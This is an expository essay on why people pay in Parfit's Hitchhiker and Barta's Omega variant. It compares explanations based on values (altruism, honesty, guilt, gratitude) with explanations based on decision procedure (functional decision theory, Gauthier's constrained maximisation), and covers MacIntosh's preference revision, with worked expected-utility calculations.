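# Why people pay in Parfit's Hitchhiker and Omega's payment problems: different values or a different way of deciding

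## The hitchhiker's choice and the two explanations of it

In the thought experiment known as Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds a person dying of thirst in a desert. He will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him when they arrive, but by then she will have nothing to gain by paying. The problem is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), who described the original case in *Reasons and Persons*. It is now a standard test in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. An agent who follows either of the two best-known decision theories would keep the money once in town, so a driver who can foresee this would leave the agent in the desert.

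Many people who hear the story feel that she should pay. Perhaps they care about something besides survival and money, such as keeping their word. Or perhaps they care only about survival and money, but choose by some method other than picking whichever act is better for them at that moment. Either way the driver gets paid, so the payment alone does not show which explanation is true. The difference matters to anyone who wants to build an agent that pays, because the agent would need different goals under the first explanation and a different way of choosing under the second.

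### From the desert to the cash machine

The driver first examines the hitchhiker, usually by asking her a question and watching her face. He then predicts whether she would pay if he brought her to town. If he expects her to pay, he takes her there; otherwise, he drives on. She chooses whether to hand over the money only after she has arrived safely.

By then the driver cannot put her back in the desert, and the story leaves out courts, gossip and any second meeting, so she loses nothing by refusing to pay. Parfit wanted a case like this, in which someone never makes the worse choice for himself and still does badly because of the sort of person he is. He set aside the thief who steals whenever he expects to get away with it and ends up in prison, because that man's trouble comes from bad judgement.

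The driver tries to read the hitchhiker's disposition, meaning her settled tendency to choose in a certain way. Her act in town comes too late to influence him, so he has only earlier signs of what she would do.

### Three versions of the rescuer

Parfit's original story is milder than the versions that now carry his name, since nobody dies and the reward has no stated amount. He imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert where the only other driver is a stranger. He offers the stranger a great reward for a lift home, but he cannot pay until they get there. He is "transparent", meaning that he cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Such a man can love his family and friends, and much of his happiness may come from theirs, but he puts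 himself first where his interests and theirs conflict. He knows that he would break his promise once he was home, and the stranger can tell, so he spends the night in the desert.

Parfit thinks the man cannot simply decide to keep his promise, however useful the decision would be. The man knows that paying will be worse for him when the time comes, and that he never does what is worse for him, so he knows he will not pay. Nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. If he does manage to decide, he must believe that he is not the never self-denying man of the story, and Parfit adds the assumption that he would believe this only if it were true. Parfit mentions this assumption only briefly, but it is important because the stranger can see only what the man believes he will do, not what he will actually do. Without it, a man who sincerely but wrongly expected to pay would get his lift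 home and then keep the money.

The version most people now know comes from a post on LessWrong, an internet forum. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, replaced the uncomfortable night with death by thirst and set the price at $100 from a cash machine. The driver is Paul Ekman, a real psychologist known for his work on microexpressions, brief facial movements that reveal what a person feels. Both the driver and the hitchhiker are perfectly selfish. The hitchhiker says she will pay, but the driver sees that she is lying and drives off.

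In Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, a later encyclopedia entry built on the same text, the driver charges $1,000 and questions the hitchhiker more closely. He also asks whether she has really thought through what she will do, and whether she is trying to think one thing now while knowing that she will probably think another in the city. These questions close much of the gap that Parfit closed by assumption, because a hitchhiker who has talked herself into being sincere for the moment is likely to fail them.

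Yudkowsky's change to the characters matters as much as his change to the stakes. He makes the hitchhiker selfish, so she won't pay out of kindness or honour, but a reader imagining herself in the desert still might. Arbital grants in an aside that the reader would keep the promise out of honesty, then asks whether that reader would survive if she were an ideal selfish agent instead. Someone who feels that the hitchhiker should pay may be judging what a selfish agent should do, or may be reporting what a decent person would do.

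In *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, Silas Barta (2010) replaces the human driver with Omega, an imagined being that predicts choices with perfect or near-perfect accuracy and acts on the prediction. Omega finds a dying traveller and rescues her only if it predicts that, after recovering, she will give it one cent from her bank account. She isn't asked anything and makes no promise. Omega relies on its prediction of what she will do, so she can't be rescued for sincerely but wrongly believing that she would pay, as she might be by a human driver. Barta says he made the price absurdly low to make sure the case triggered the relevant intuitions.

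Removing the promise rules out a dislike of breaking promises as the explanation for her payment, which helps separate the two accounts. But Barta's version has two drawbacks. A human driver has an ordinary reason to want $1,000 and to avoid passengers who will cheat him, whereas Omega's interest in a cent is unexplained, and readers may not trust their reactions to a being whose motives they cannot guess. A cent is also so little that the faintest goodwill towards a rescuer would be enough to explain paying it, while paying $1,000 would take considerable goodwill.

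### Why the standard theories refuse in town

Two pieces of vocabulary keep the rest of the argument straight. A utility function is a numerical ranking of outcomes that says how much an agent values each of them. A decision theory is a rule that takes an agent's beliefs and utility function and returns a choice. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the expected utility of an act *a* as a sum over the possible outcomes *o*:

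EU(*a*) = Σ P(*a* → *o*; *x*) × U(*o*)

U(*o*) is the utility of outcome *o*, and *x* is everything the agent has observed. P(*a* → *o*; *x*) is the probability that *o* would occur in the hypothetical case in which she does *a*. Under each theory, she should choose the act with the highest total. The standard theories differ only in how she should construct the hypothetical case.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), the hitchhiker ranks acts by what they would cause. She imagines changing her act and everything it causes, while holding the rest of the world fixed. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be, given all that she knows. She treats "I pay" as information and asks how likely each outcome is if it is true.

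At the cash machine, she must decide whether to pay the $1,000. If she follows CDT, she reasons that paying would cause her to be $1,000 poorer and that nothing she does in the city can put her back in the desert. Paying scores −1,000 and refusing scores 0, so she refuses. If she follows EDT, the scores are the same and she also refuses. She already knows that she is safe, so learning that she had paid would tell her nothing new about her rescue, only that she had lost $1,000.

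Whether an EDT agent pays depends on whether she knows she has been rescued. If she had to decide blindfolded, not knowing whether she was in the driver's car or still in the desert, paying would be good news, because drivers of this sort rescue people who pay. An EDT agent would therefore pay. A CDT agent would still refuse, since the driver has already decided and her choice cannot cause him to change his mind. Without the blindfold, the EDT agent would see that she was in the car and would also refuse.

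If the hitchhiker is clever enough to follow the reasoning above, she can follow it in the desert. She therefore knows while the driver is watching her that she would refuse to pay once in the city, so she cannot honestly promise to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares add that CDT and EDT agents would both do better if they could bind themselves in advance to pay. An enforceable contract signed before the drive would save either agent, but none is available in the story.

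### What payers and refusers can expect

How much the hitchhiker loses by refusing to pay depends on how well the driver detects lies. Yudkowsky and Soares set the driver's accuracy at 99%, the loss from death at the equivalent of $1,000,000, and the price of the ride at $1,000. The dollars stand for utility, so these figures are the hitchhiker's stated payoffs, meaning the self-interested values that the problem assigns to rescue, death and the price. Rescue without payment counts as a loss of zero.

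Let *p* be the driver's accuracy, the probability that he is right about the person in front of him, and let it be the same for payers and refusers. If she is a payer, he recognises this with probability *p*, takes her to town and collects $1,000. With probability 1 − *p* he misjudges her and she dies. Her expected loss is

1,000*p* + 1,000,000(1 − *p*).

If she is a refuser, he sees through her with probability *p* and leaves her. With probability 1 − *p* he takes her by mistake and she loses nothing. Her expected loss is

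1,000,000*p*.

At *p* = 0.99 the payer expects to lose 990 + 10,000 = $10,990, and the refuser expects to lose $990,000. Less than a tenth of the payer's expected loss is the money she hands over. The rest comes from the risk that the driver wrongly predicts she won't pay.

The two kinds of hitchhiker do equally well when 1,000,000 = 1,999,000*p*, so *p* = 1,000/1,999, or about 0.50025. Above this accuracy, it is better to be a payer.

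| Driver's accuracy | Payer's expected loss | Refuser's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $500,500 | $500,000 |
| 0.60 | $400,600 | $600,000 |
| 0.75 | $250,750 | $750,000 |
| 0.99 | $10,990 | $990,000 |
| 1.00 | $1,000 | $1,000,000 |

A driver who is right six times in ten gives her reason to wish that she were a payer, so the case does not require a near-perfect predictor. Arbital makes the same point, that a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces still raises the problem if the shift in her chance of survival is worth more to her than $1,000. The break-even accuracy is close to 0.5 because the price is so small compared with the value of her life. In general, for a price *c* and a loss from death *L*, the break-even accuracy is *L*/(2*L* − *c*). At a price of $500,000 it would be about 0.67, and it approaches 1 as the price approaches the full value of her life.

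The driver also doesn't have to predict payers and refusers equally well. A payer does better on average whenever the difference between a payer's and a refuser's chance of rescue, multiplied by $1,000,000, exceeds the $1,000 price multiplied by the payer's chance of rescue. If the driver rescues every payer and 95% of refusers, refusing is still worse, because the refuser runs a 5% risk of death, an expected loss of $50,000, to avoid paying $1,000.

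None of this contradicts the sums at the cash machine. If a thousand payers and a thousand refusers each meet a driver who is 99% accurate, on average 990 payers and ten refusers reach town. Each of those ten refusers is then $1,000 better off than any payer in town. A CDT or EDT agent compares the people at the cash machine, while the expected losses compare the people in the desert. Both comparisons are correct, but they leave open whether a self-interested person in town should act on the one at the cash machine, which favours refusing, or the one in the desert, which favours paying and led to her rescue.

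### Two ways to explain the payment

Suppose the traveller in the one-cent version wakes up, recovers and pays. Barta offers two theories of why. In theory 1a, her utility function gives positive weight to benefits for Omega as well as for herself, and she values Omega having the cent more than keeping it herself. In theory 1b, she values only what benefits herself, but she is limited to decision theories that can survive a test like Omega's, because a traveller with any other decision theory would have died in the desert before she could choose whether to pay. Barta holds that observing her behaviour could not distinguish the two theories, and he prefers 1b because it is simpler.

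Theory 1a is an example of what we can call the payoff explanation, which is that people pay because they value something the stated payoffs leave out. This could be the rescuer's welfare, keeping one's word (in Parfit's version), or repaying a kindness (in all three versions). On this view, the calculation at the cash machine is wrong because it doesn't use the hitchhiker's own payoffs. If having dealt honestly with the driver is worth $1,500 to her, then paying is worth +500 and refusing is worth 0, so she pays even if she follows CDT. The driver can see from her face that she means to pay, and takes her to town.

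Theory 1b belongs to the procedure explanation, which holds that people pay because of how they decide and that their values are still self-interested. The stated payoffs match what the hitchhiker values, and she would rather keep the $1,000. She pays it anyway because of the rule she uses to choose an act based on her values.

Barta's wording fits two different people. One agrees, at the cash machine, that refusing would be better for her, but she follows a rule that limits the pursuit of her own interest. Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself into such a person, although he considered the payment itself irrational. The other person follows a decision theory that ranks paying first by her own self-interested values, so she does not agree that refusing is better. The best-known theory of this sort is functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent ranks the possible outputs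 of her decision procedure and counts their effect on predictions of that procedure. Barta describes a mind that recognises paying as optimal "in a self-interested sense", which fits the second person, but he then has this mind act "in defiance of" its concern for future consequences, which sounds more like the first.

The expected-utility formula helps distinguish these possibilities. The payoff explanation corrects U, the values. The FDT explanation leaves U alone and changes P, the probabilities that the agent assigns to outcomes when she imagines paying or refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares stress this point, which they take from the philosopher James Joyce. He wrote that decision theories disagree about the standpoint from which to evaluate acts and are not competing theories of value. The rule-keeper can have the same U and P as a CDT agent, but she departs from the instruction to choose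 the act with the highest expected utility.

The hitchhikers would answer differently if asked, with their cards already in the machine, whether they would be better off walking away. The rule-keeper would say yes but pay anyway. The follower of FDT would say no. The woman described by theory 1a might say that she would be richer, but that being richer is not all she wants.

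## Valuing the outcomes differently

Standard theories of choice do not require anyone to be selfish. Morris and Ripstein, in *Practical Rationality and Preference*, note that the interests in these theories always belong to some agent but need not be about that agent, even though examples about money can give that impression. In *Guilt in Games*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2007) similarly distinguish players' material outcomes, given as sums of money, from their preferences. A hitchhiker who hands over $1,000 and gets nothing back may therefore be following CDT, given what she cares about. Anyone who defends the payoff explanation has to say what she cares about and how much she would have to care about it to pay.

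### Four reasons to hand over the money

Let *c* be the price of the ride, with all values in dollars. If only the stated payoffs count, a hitchhiker at the cash machine gets −*c* for paying and 0 for refusing. Each motive below changes one of those two numbers.

She might care about the driver. Suppose she values a dollar in his pocket as much as *w* dollars in her own. By paying she loses *c* and gains *wc*, so she pays only if *w* is greater than 1. This is a demanding condition, because she must care more about a stranger's money than about her own. It also doesn't depend on the price. If *w* were 1.1, she would pay the $1,000 and then give him everything else in her account, but at 0.9 she wouldn't pay even a cent. Barta's theory 1a, in which the traveller would rather Omega had the cent than keep it, requires a *w* above 1 if she and Omega value a cent equally.

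The condition is easier to meet if the driver is poor. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to a person's wealth, and she is ten times as rich as he is, then *w* only has to exceed 0.1 when the payment is small. But she would then have the same reason to give the money to any other equally poor person she met in town, whereas people who feel that she should pay usually feel that she should pay this driver in particular.

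Honesty explains that better. Let *g* be the utility she loses by breaking her word. If she pays, her utility is −*c*, and if she refuses, it is −*g*, so she pays if *g* exceeds *c*. The philosopher Alexander Pruss (2015) models commitments this way in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*. In his model, a promise lowers the utility of breaking it and leaves the utility of keeping it unchanged. He argues that if people gained utility by keeping promises, they would have a reason to promise things they were going to do anyway, such as eating breakfast. Pruss thinks that someone who fails to keep a commitment is worse off for it, whether or not she feels guilty.

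If *g* is $1,500, she pays a driver who charges $1,000. But a driver who charges $2,000 will see that she wouldn't pay, and he will leave her in the desert even though her life is worth $1,000,000 to her. The most she can credibly offer depends on how much she hates breaking her word, not on how much she wants to live. An honest person might mind breaking a large promise more than a small one, in which case *g* would rise with the price.

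Guilt is a different motive from honesty, since people can feel guilty about letting someone down when they have promised nothing. Battigalli and Dufwenberg work in psychological game theory, a branch of game theory in which a player's utility can depend on what people believe as well as on what happens. In their model one player lets another down if her choice leaves him with less money than he expected. Battigalli (2025), in *Trust and Guilt Aversion*, gives a simple formula for two people:

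utility = own money − θ × (what the other person expected − what he got)

The term in brackets is zero if the driver got at least what he expected, and θ (theta) measures how much she minds each dollar of his disappointment. If he expects to receive *e* dollars on average, she feels guilt of θ*e* when she refuses, so she pays if θ*e* exceeds *c*. If he is certain of payment, *e* equals *c*, and θ has to be above 1 for her to pay. Altruism has the same threshold, but guilt applies only to the money he was counting on, so she has no reason to give him the rest of her account.

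The hitchhiker cannot see what the driver expects, but she can infer some of it from what he did. Battigalli shows how with a small trust game. The first player can stop at once, leaving both players with €5, or trust the second player, who then either shares (€10 each) or takes €14 and leaves her nothing. She would trust him only if she expected at least €5 from doing so. Knowing this, he can tell that taking the money would gain him €4 more than by sharing and disappoint her by at least €5. He therefore shares if θ is above 0.8. The hitchhiker can reason the same way about her driver. If he picks up only people he is at least 80% sure will pay, he expects at least $800, and any θ above 1.25 is enough to make her pay.

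The driver's prediction can help make itself true. With θ at 1.5, the hitchhiker pays if she thinks he expects more than about $667. If she thinks he took her out of charity and expects nothing, she keeps the money. A promise matters here because it raises his expectation and her belief about it. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) tested this idea in the laboratory in *Promises & Partnership*.

The hitchhiker need not feel guilty about all of a greedy driver's disappointment, because Battigalli allows for a limit on the expectations that count, and suggests an equal share of the greatest possible gain as an example. The gain from a rescue is close to $1,000,000, so by that standard a driver could expect nearly $500,000, and $1,000 is modest. If she instead thinks a fair fare is $200, her guilt from refusing is equivalent to losing only 200θ dollars, and she pays $1,000 only if θ is above 5.

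Battigalli and Dufwenberg also describe a second kind of guilt, in which a person dislikes being blamed and so cares how far the other person thinks she meant to let him down. If she could pretend that the cash machine was broken, she would be tempted to do so, while someone who minds the disappointment itself would gain nothing by it. Social pressure is a related motive. Malmendier and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reciprocity*, list the usual explanations for repaying kindness and add that social pressure seems to be just as important in studies of sharing. A hitchhiker might pay for that reason alone if the driver is standing next to the cash machine.

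Gratitude is the remaining motive. Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) starts from the observation that people like to help those who help them and hurt those who hurt them. As lecture slides from Columbia University present it, his formula adds to a player's material payoff the kindness she thinks the other player has shown her, multiplied by the kindness she shows him. She therefore gains by repaying kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness. In a simplified version, she pays if *rk* exceeds *c*, where *k* is how kind she thinks the driver was, from 0 to 1, and *r* is what repaying a completely kind act is worth to her. In Rabin's model, fairness affects the outcome less as the material stakes grow, so gratitude is a more convincing reason for paying Omega's cent than for paying $1,000.

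Whether the driver was kind is debatable. He saved her life, but he did it for the money and would have left her to die if he had read her face differently. Falk and Fischbacher argue in *A Theory of Reciprocity* that people judge an act's kindness by both its consequences and the intention behind it. In an experiment they cite, people reciprocated much less when the first player's move had been chosen at random, but most still reciprocated to some extent. So a hitchhiker might feel some gratitude just for being alive, though probably less than towards a driver who had asked for nothing.

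| What she values | She pays if | Needs a promise? | Needs a benefit received? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's welfare | *w* > 1 | No | No |
| Keeping her word | *g* > *c* | Yes | No |
| Not disappointing him | θ*e* > *c* | No, but a promise raises *e* | No |
| Repaying his kindness | *rk* > *c* | No | Yes |

In Barta's one-cent version, the traveller makes no promise but could still pay out of gratitude, or because Omega has predicted the payment and so expects it.

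These motives can add up, so none of them has to be very strong. A hitchhiker who has promised the driver $1,000 might value his money at a fifth of her own, which makes his gain worth $200 to her. She might also give up $400 to keep her word, $300 to avoid disappointing him (30 cents for each dollar promised), and $200 out of gratitude. None of these motives alone would make her pay, but together they are worth $1,100, so she pays. An ordinary decent person has several of these motives at once, which makes altruism more plausible as part of the explanation than as all of it.

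### An honest hitchhiker and an observant driver

Perplexed, a commenter on Barta's LessWrong post, thought that people's values were enough to explain why the hitchhiker pays. Perplexed disliked examples with omniscient beings and the idea that natural selection had given people a peculiar decision theory to cope with them. Perplexed preferred to assume that evolution had left people with a more or less rational way of deciding but had changed what they want, made them bad liars, and given them an aversion to breaking promises. The economist Robert Frank had earlier built a similar model of conscience.

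On this view, the hitchhiker's promise to pay is rational because she wants to live. The driver, who is observant but not omniscient, watches her body language and concludes that she is probably not lying, so it is rational for him to take her. In town she pays because breaking the promise would feel worse than losing the money. Every step follows from the decision theory in economics textbooks. Perplexed compared this with parental care, which economists describe by including the children's welfare in the parents' utility functions, without inventing a new theory of choice for parents.

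The account deals well with the problem of Parfit's never self-denying man, who could not decide to keep his promise. An honest hitchhiker with *g* above *c* knows in the desert that she will pay in town, so she can promise sincerely. A driver who can tell whether she is sincere can therefore tell whether she will pay.

But such an account can easily become too flexible. The commenter Perplexed defined utility as whatever a person's decisions maximise. On that definition, everyone who pays must value paying, so the payoff explanation can never be wrong. Another commenter pointed out that any behaviour can be explained this way, by giving a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The explanation can be tested only if someone fixes the size of *g*, θ or *r* independently of the payment. For example, a *g* of $1,500 implies that she will refuse to pay $2,000, which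 could turn out to be false.

Perplexed made the claim for human beings only, and left open whether artificial agents might need a different decision theory.

### Coming to want to pay

An honest person in the desert is lucky to have her values. The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks that someone without them should acquire them. In *Preference's Progress* (1991) he discusses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both confess. He imagines that each suspect can see the other's motives and can change his own before choosing. The hitchhiker is in a similar position, because the driver will help her only if she has a reason to pay him afterwards.

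MacIntosh keeps the rule that a rational choice is the one that best satisfies the preferences a person has when she chooses, but he also applies it to the preferences themselves. He holds that a set of preferences is rational to have only if having a different set would not satisfy it better. The hitchhiker's selfish preferences fail this test in the desert. She wants above all to live, and she is more likely to live if she comes to care more about paying her rescuer than about keeping $1,000. So she should change what she wants, and in town she pays because she now wants to.

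MacIntosh shows that players in the prisoner's dilemma may still have no reason to cooperate even if their preferences change and both rank joint cooperation first. Suppose a player values joint cooperation at 40, cheating a cooperator at 30, joint cheating at 20 and being cheated at 10, and thinks the other is equally likely to cooperate or cheat. Cooperating is then worth 25 (half of 40 plus half of 10), and so is cheating (half of 30 plus half of 20), so he has no reason to prefer either. MacIntosh's solution is a preference for cooperating with people who have suitable preferences of their own. The hitchhiker needs only a preference for paying the driver, because he has already done his part by the time she chooses.

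He also wants the change to be as small as possible. *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality* (1992) illustrates this with a country that can prevent a nuclear attack only if it would really retaliate. Its leader should come to prefer retaliating only against attackers whom the threat could have deterred, and should otherwise go on avoiding harm as before, without coming to enjoy causing it. By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker should come to want to pay drivers who would have left her behind if she had been going to refuse, but she needn't start paying people who would have rescued her anyway.

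MacIntosh could have let the hitchhiker keep her old preferences and act against them. In a similar proposal by David Gauthier, a person adopts a disposition to cooperate because it will benefit her, and then cooperates because of the disposition. MacIntosh objects that a disposition to pay benefits the hitchhiker in the desert, by getting her rescued, but its only remaining effect in town is to cost her $1,000. The reasoning that led her to adopt it now gives her a reason to drop it. If she cannot drop it, it makes her pay without giving her a reason to.

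MacIntosh also has a deeper objection. When people explain why an action was rational, they say that they wanted to do it or that it would get them something they wanted. If the hitchhiker has no wish to pay and nothing to gain from it, she can give neither explanation, and MacIntosh considers such a payment a standard example of irrationality. Gauthier would reply that the disposition is itself the reason. MacIntosh's argument will not persuade someone who already accepts this, but it does show that she must also accept that she can have a good reason to do something she would, all things considered, rather not do.

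Wolfgang Schwarz has suggested a similar approach for designing agents, in which the designer gives them care for other people from the start.

### Whether the change is possible and whether it lasts

MacIntosh's advice is useless if nobody can follow it. Most of us can't decide to like something because liking it would be convenient, and a dying hitchhiker has only a few minutes. MacIntosh answers that a basic preference, like a belief, can change without our doing anything to change it. A reasonable person who sees rain doesn't have to make herself believe that it is raining. Similarly, he thinks an ideally rational person who saw that she would be better off wanting to pay would simply begin to want to.

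There is an objection to the comparison with belief. If someone offers me money to believe that it is dry outside, I have a reason to want the belief but no evidence for it, so believing it would be irrational. MacIntosh agrees, but he thinks preferences are different because they don't need to be supported by evidence, so a useful change of preference wouldn't violate any standard. People who think that only some things are really worth wanting will disagree, although MacIntosh argues that his proposal could hold even if they are right.

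Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows how hard it can be to change your preferences. A billionaire offers you $1,000,000 if tonight you intend to drink a poison tomorrow that will make you ill for a while. You get the money for the intention, even if you don't drink. MacIntosh says that you should come to prefer drinking this particular glass, and then drink it. But he grants that many people may be unable to form that preference, and that they would be foolish to buy a house in expectation of money they will never get. If training could produce the preference, they should train if it is still worthwhile given what the training involves.

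A hitchhiker has no time to train herself to have new values, so unless she can change them at once, she must have had the right ones before her car broke down. MacIntosh's everyday example of how values might change for the sake of the old ones is a teenager who wants to be accepted and finds that he will be accepted only if he stops caring what others think. Real people may well have learned to value promises in a similar way, because those who did were trusted. As an account of why people pay, then, MacIntosh's proposal depends on what happened to them years earlier. It works better as advice for an ideal agent who can change her desires as easily as her beliefs.

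Suppose she manages to change her preferences and arrives in town. Paying no longer makes her safer, so she might change her preferences back and keep the money. MacIntosh replies that she has no reason to. She adopted the new preference because it was useful, but she now wants to pay for its own sake, and that wish does not disappear when it stops being useful. By her present values, becoming selfish again would be a mistake because it would lead her not to pay. Similarly, someone who took up the piano to impress another person, and came to love it, does not stop playing when that person leaves.

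This works only if her new values have replaced her selfish ones. If she keeps asking which preferences would make her richest, her answer will change once she reaches town, and she will go back to being selfish. A driver who is good at predicting her behavior would foresee this and refuse to take her.

Pruss avoids the problem without requiring a complete change in the agent's values. He imagines an agent who can lower the utility of any outcome but not raise it. In the desert, she could put a penalty of $1,500 on refusing to pay. In town, she would lose $1,000 by paying and $1,500 by refusing, and she could not remove the penalty. She could make refusal the better option only by adding a penalty of more than $500 to paying, and she would then refuse and lose $1,500. She therefore does better to pay. Pruss secures her payment by limiting how she can change her values, whereas MacIntosh has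 to rely on her not wanting to change them, though he doesn't need to explain why she could lower a utility but not raise it.

For MacIntosh, a change of preferences is justified only if it helps to bring about what the person wanted before the change. He treats utility as a record of what a person prefers and how strongly, not as something she should try to maximize. A hitchhiker who could choose her values therefore couldn't justify coming to love dying of thirst on the grounds that it would satisfy her new preferences. She could justify coming to want to pay, because she wanted to live and with that change she probably will.

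MacIntosh accepts that the payment, considered alone, is still a loss by the agent's old standards. Her old preferences favoured changing but don't favour paying, and she doesn't mind because she no longer has them. MacIntosh reports that Kavka called such a change a corruption, since the agent arranges to become someone who does what she now considers wrong. MacIntosh replies that the agent has become worse only by the standard of her old preferences, and by that standard she was right to change. That seems a fair reply when the choice is between dying and losing $1,000. But the person in the desert and the person at the cash machine still disagree, although MacIntosh has turned this into a disagreement between what she used to want and what she wants now.

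### The hitchhiker who cares only about herself

Yudkowsky's hitchhiker is selfish by definition. For her, *w*, *g*, θ and *r* are all zero, and the $1,000 stands for everything she would lose by paying. An objector can therefore say that the payoff explanation misses the point, because it describes a different person who would pay, while the problem is about what this hitchhiker should do.

The usual reply is that readers may not be thinking about the problem as stated. Few people have met anybody who is perfectly selfish, and a story about a promise to a man who saves your life involves many things that ordinary people care about. A reader who agrees to ignore them may still respond as if they were there. Perplexed said much the same about the prisoner's dilemma. If people feel that the suspects shouldn't betray each other, they may be imagining suspects who dislike betraying a friend,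 and the numbers in the problem are then wrong for those suspects.

This plausibly explains a quick reaction to the story, but it is less plausible for people who have thought about the stipulation and still say that she should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of expected losses does not depend on honesty or gratitude, so pointing out that readers are honest and grateful does not refute it. The reply does show that the popularity of the intuition is weak evidence for the argument, since many people would probably have the intuition anyway.

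MacIntosh advises the selfish hitchhiker to stop being selfish before the driver assesses her. If the story allows this, she pays in town because her values have changed. If the story requires her to remain selfish until she reaches the cash machine, MacIntosh agrees with the causal decision theorist that she should keep the money, and a driver who can foresee that will leave her in the desert.

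## Constraining the pursuit of one's own interest

The philosopher David Gauthier thought a selfish hitchhiker could rationally pay without first acquiring a desire to pay. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argued that self-interested people would agree to limit how they pursue their interests, and that morality consists of those limits. In his Tanner lecture, *The Incompleat Egoist*, he describes this as making moral theory part of the theory of rational choice.

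Gauthier expected that people brought up to keep agreements would feel guilty about breaking them. But as MacIntosh (1989) shows in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier chose not to rely on guilt because he wanted to convince someone who doesn't feel it. His argument therefore supports the procedure explanation, and in particular the rule-keeper version of it, in which a person pays while admitting that refusing would be better for her.

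### Choosing how to choose

A straightforward maximiser, in Gauthier's terms, always picks the act with the highest expected utility for herself. If two such people agree to stay silent in the prisoner's dilemma, each will break the agreement, and both will end up worse off, by the standard they use to choose, than if they had kept it.

He next applies the same standard to ways of choosing. A person can ask which disposition would give her the highest expected utility over her life, given how others will treat her if she has it. He proposes constrained maximisation as the alternative. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial and roughly fair agreements with people she expects to keep them too, even when she could gain by cheating. With everyone else she behaves like a straightforward maximiser, so cheats cannot exploit her if she recognises them.

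If other people can see what a constrained maximiser is like, they will make agreements with her that they would refuse to make with a straightforward maximiser. This gives her a self-interested reason to stop choosing each act by self-interest. Gauthier insisted that constrained maximisation was not straightforward maximisation "in its most effective disguise". She doesn't keep her agreements to protect her reputation or win repeat business, since a straightforward maximiser would do that too.

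So far Gauthier has argued only that it is useful to be this kind of person. To show that keeping the agreement is itself rational, he changes the test for whether an act is rational. The standard test is whether the act maximises the agent's expected utility. Gauthier instead asks whether it expresses a disposition that maximises her expected utility.

### How well others must be able to read her

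Gauthier's argument is easiest to make if people are transparent, because then nobody can cheat a constrained maximiser. He thought real people were translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. So a constrained maximiser will sometimes fail to recognise a possible partner and will sometimes trust a cheat. Whether her disposition benefits her depends on how often each happens.

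Suppose two strangers meet in a prisoner's dilemma. Exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, joint cooperation 2/3, joint cheating 1/3, and being exploited 0. Let *s* be the chance that two constrained maximisers recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward maximiser trusts him and is exploited. Let *r* now be the share of constrained maximisers in the population.

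Anyone who neither cooperates successfully nor gets involved in exploitation receives 1/3. A constrained maximiser gains another 1/3 when she meets and recognises one of her own kind, which happens with probability *rs*. She loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximiser exploits her, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. Her expected utility is

1/3 + *rs*/3 − (1 − *r*)*q*/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever he exploits a constrained maximiser, which happens with probability *rq*. His expected utility is

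1/3 + 2*rq*/3.

The first total is larger if *rs* exceeds (1 − *r*)*q* + 2*rq*, which simplifies to (1 + *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by *rq* gives Gauthier's condition:

*s*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

| Share of constrained maximisers | Recognition must be more likely than exploitation by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2.33 |
| 1.00 | 2 |

If half the population are constrained maximisers, they do better than cheats only if they are more than three times as likely to recognise each other as to fall for a cheat. When these probabilities are *s* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.2, the two dispositions do equally well, with an expected utility of 0.4 each. The required ratio is much higher when cooperators are rare. With these payoffs it never falls below 2, however common they are, because more cooperators also give a cheat more people to exploit.

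### One chooser among people who have already chosen

The calculation treats *r* as a fact that the chooser cannot affect. Gauthier did this deliberately. Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, quotes him as taking other people's dispositions as fixed while an individual works out which disposition is best for her. Sobel asks what happens if she thinks their dispositions depend on her own.

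Franssen (1994) raises a similar objection in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. He argues that Gauthier's reasoning suits a single person who can choose her disposition and is entering a population of simple rule-followers who cannot. When two rational people face each other and both can choose their dispositions, Franssen finds that they will both choose constrained maximisation only under very demanding assumptions.

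It matters that both people are choosing. Suppose *s* is 0.9 and *q* is 0.2. If both become constrained maximisers, each can expect about 0.63, and either would get only about 0.47 by becoming a straightforward maximiser instead. If both become straightforward maximisers, each can expect about 0.33, and either would get only about 0.27 by becoming a constrained maximiser instead. So in both cases, neither person has a reason to change alone. Both would prefer the first arrangement, but someone who expects the other to choose straightforward maximisation does best by choosing it as well. Gauthier's condition therefore doesn't determine which arrangement two people who are both still choosing should expect.

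This objection is much weaker in the hitchhiker's case, because her driver is almost one of Franssen's rule-followers. She can treat his rule as fixed and ask which disposition would serve her best.

She also doesn't need him to be as good a judge of character as Gauthier's strangers. He has already rescued her by the time she chooses whether to pay, so he cannot exploit her. Let *s* now be the chance that he rescues a payer, and *q* the chance that he mistakes a refuser for a payer and rescues her. If her payoffs were 1 for a free rescue, 2/3 for a paid one, and 1/3 for being left behind, being a payer would be better whenever *s*/*q* exceeded 2. This matches the bottom row of the table, where there is nobody to exploit a cooperator.

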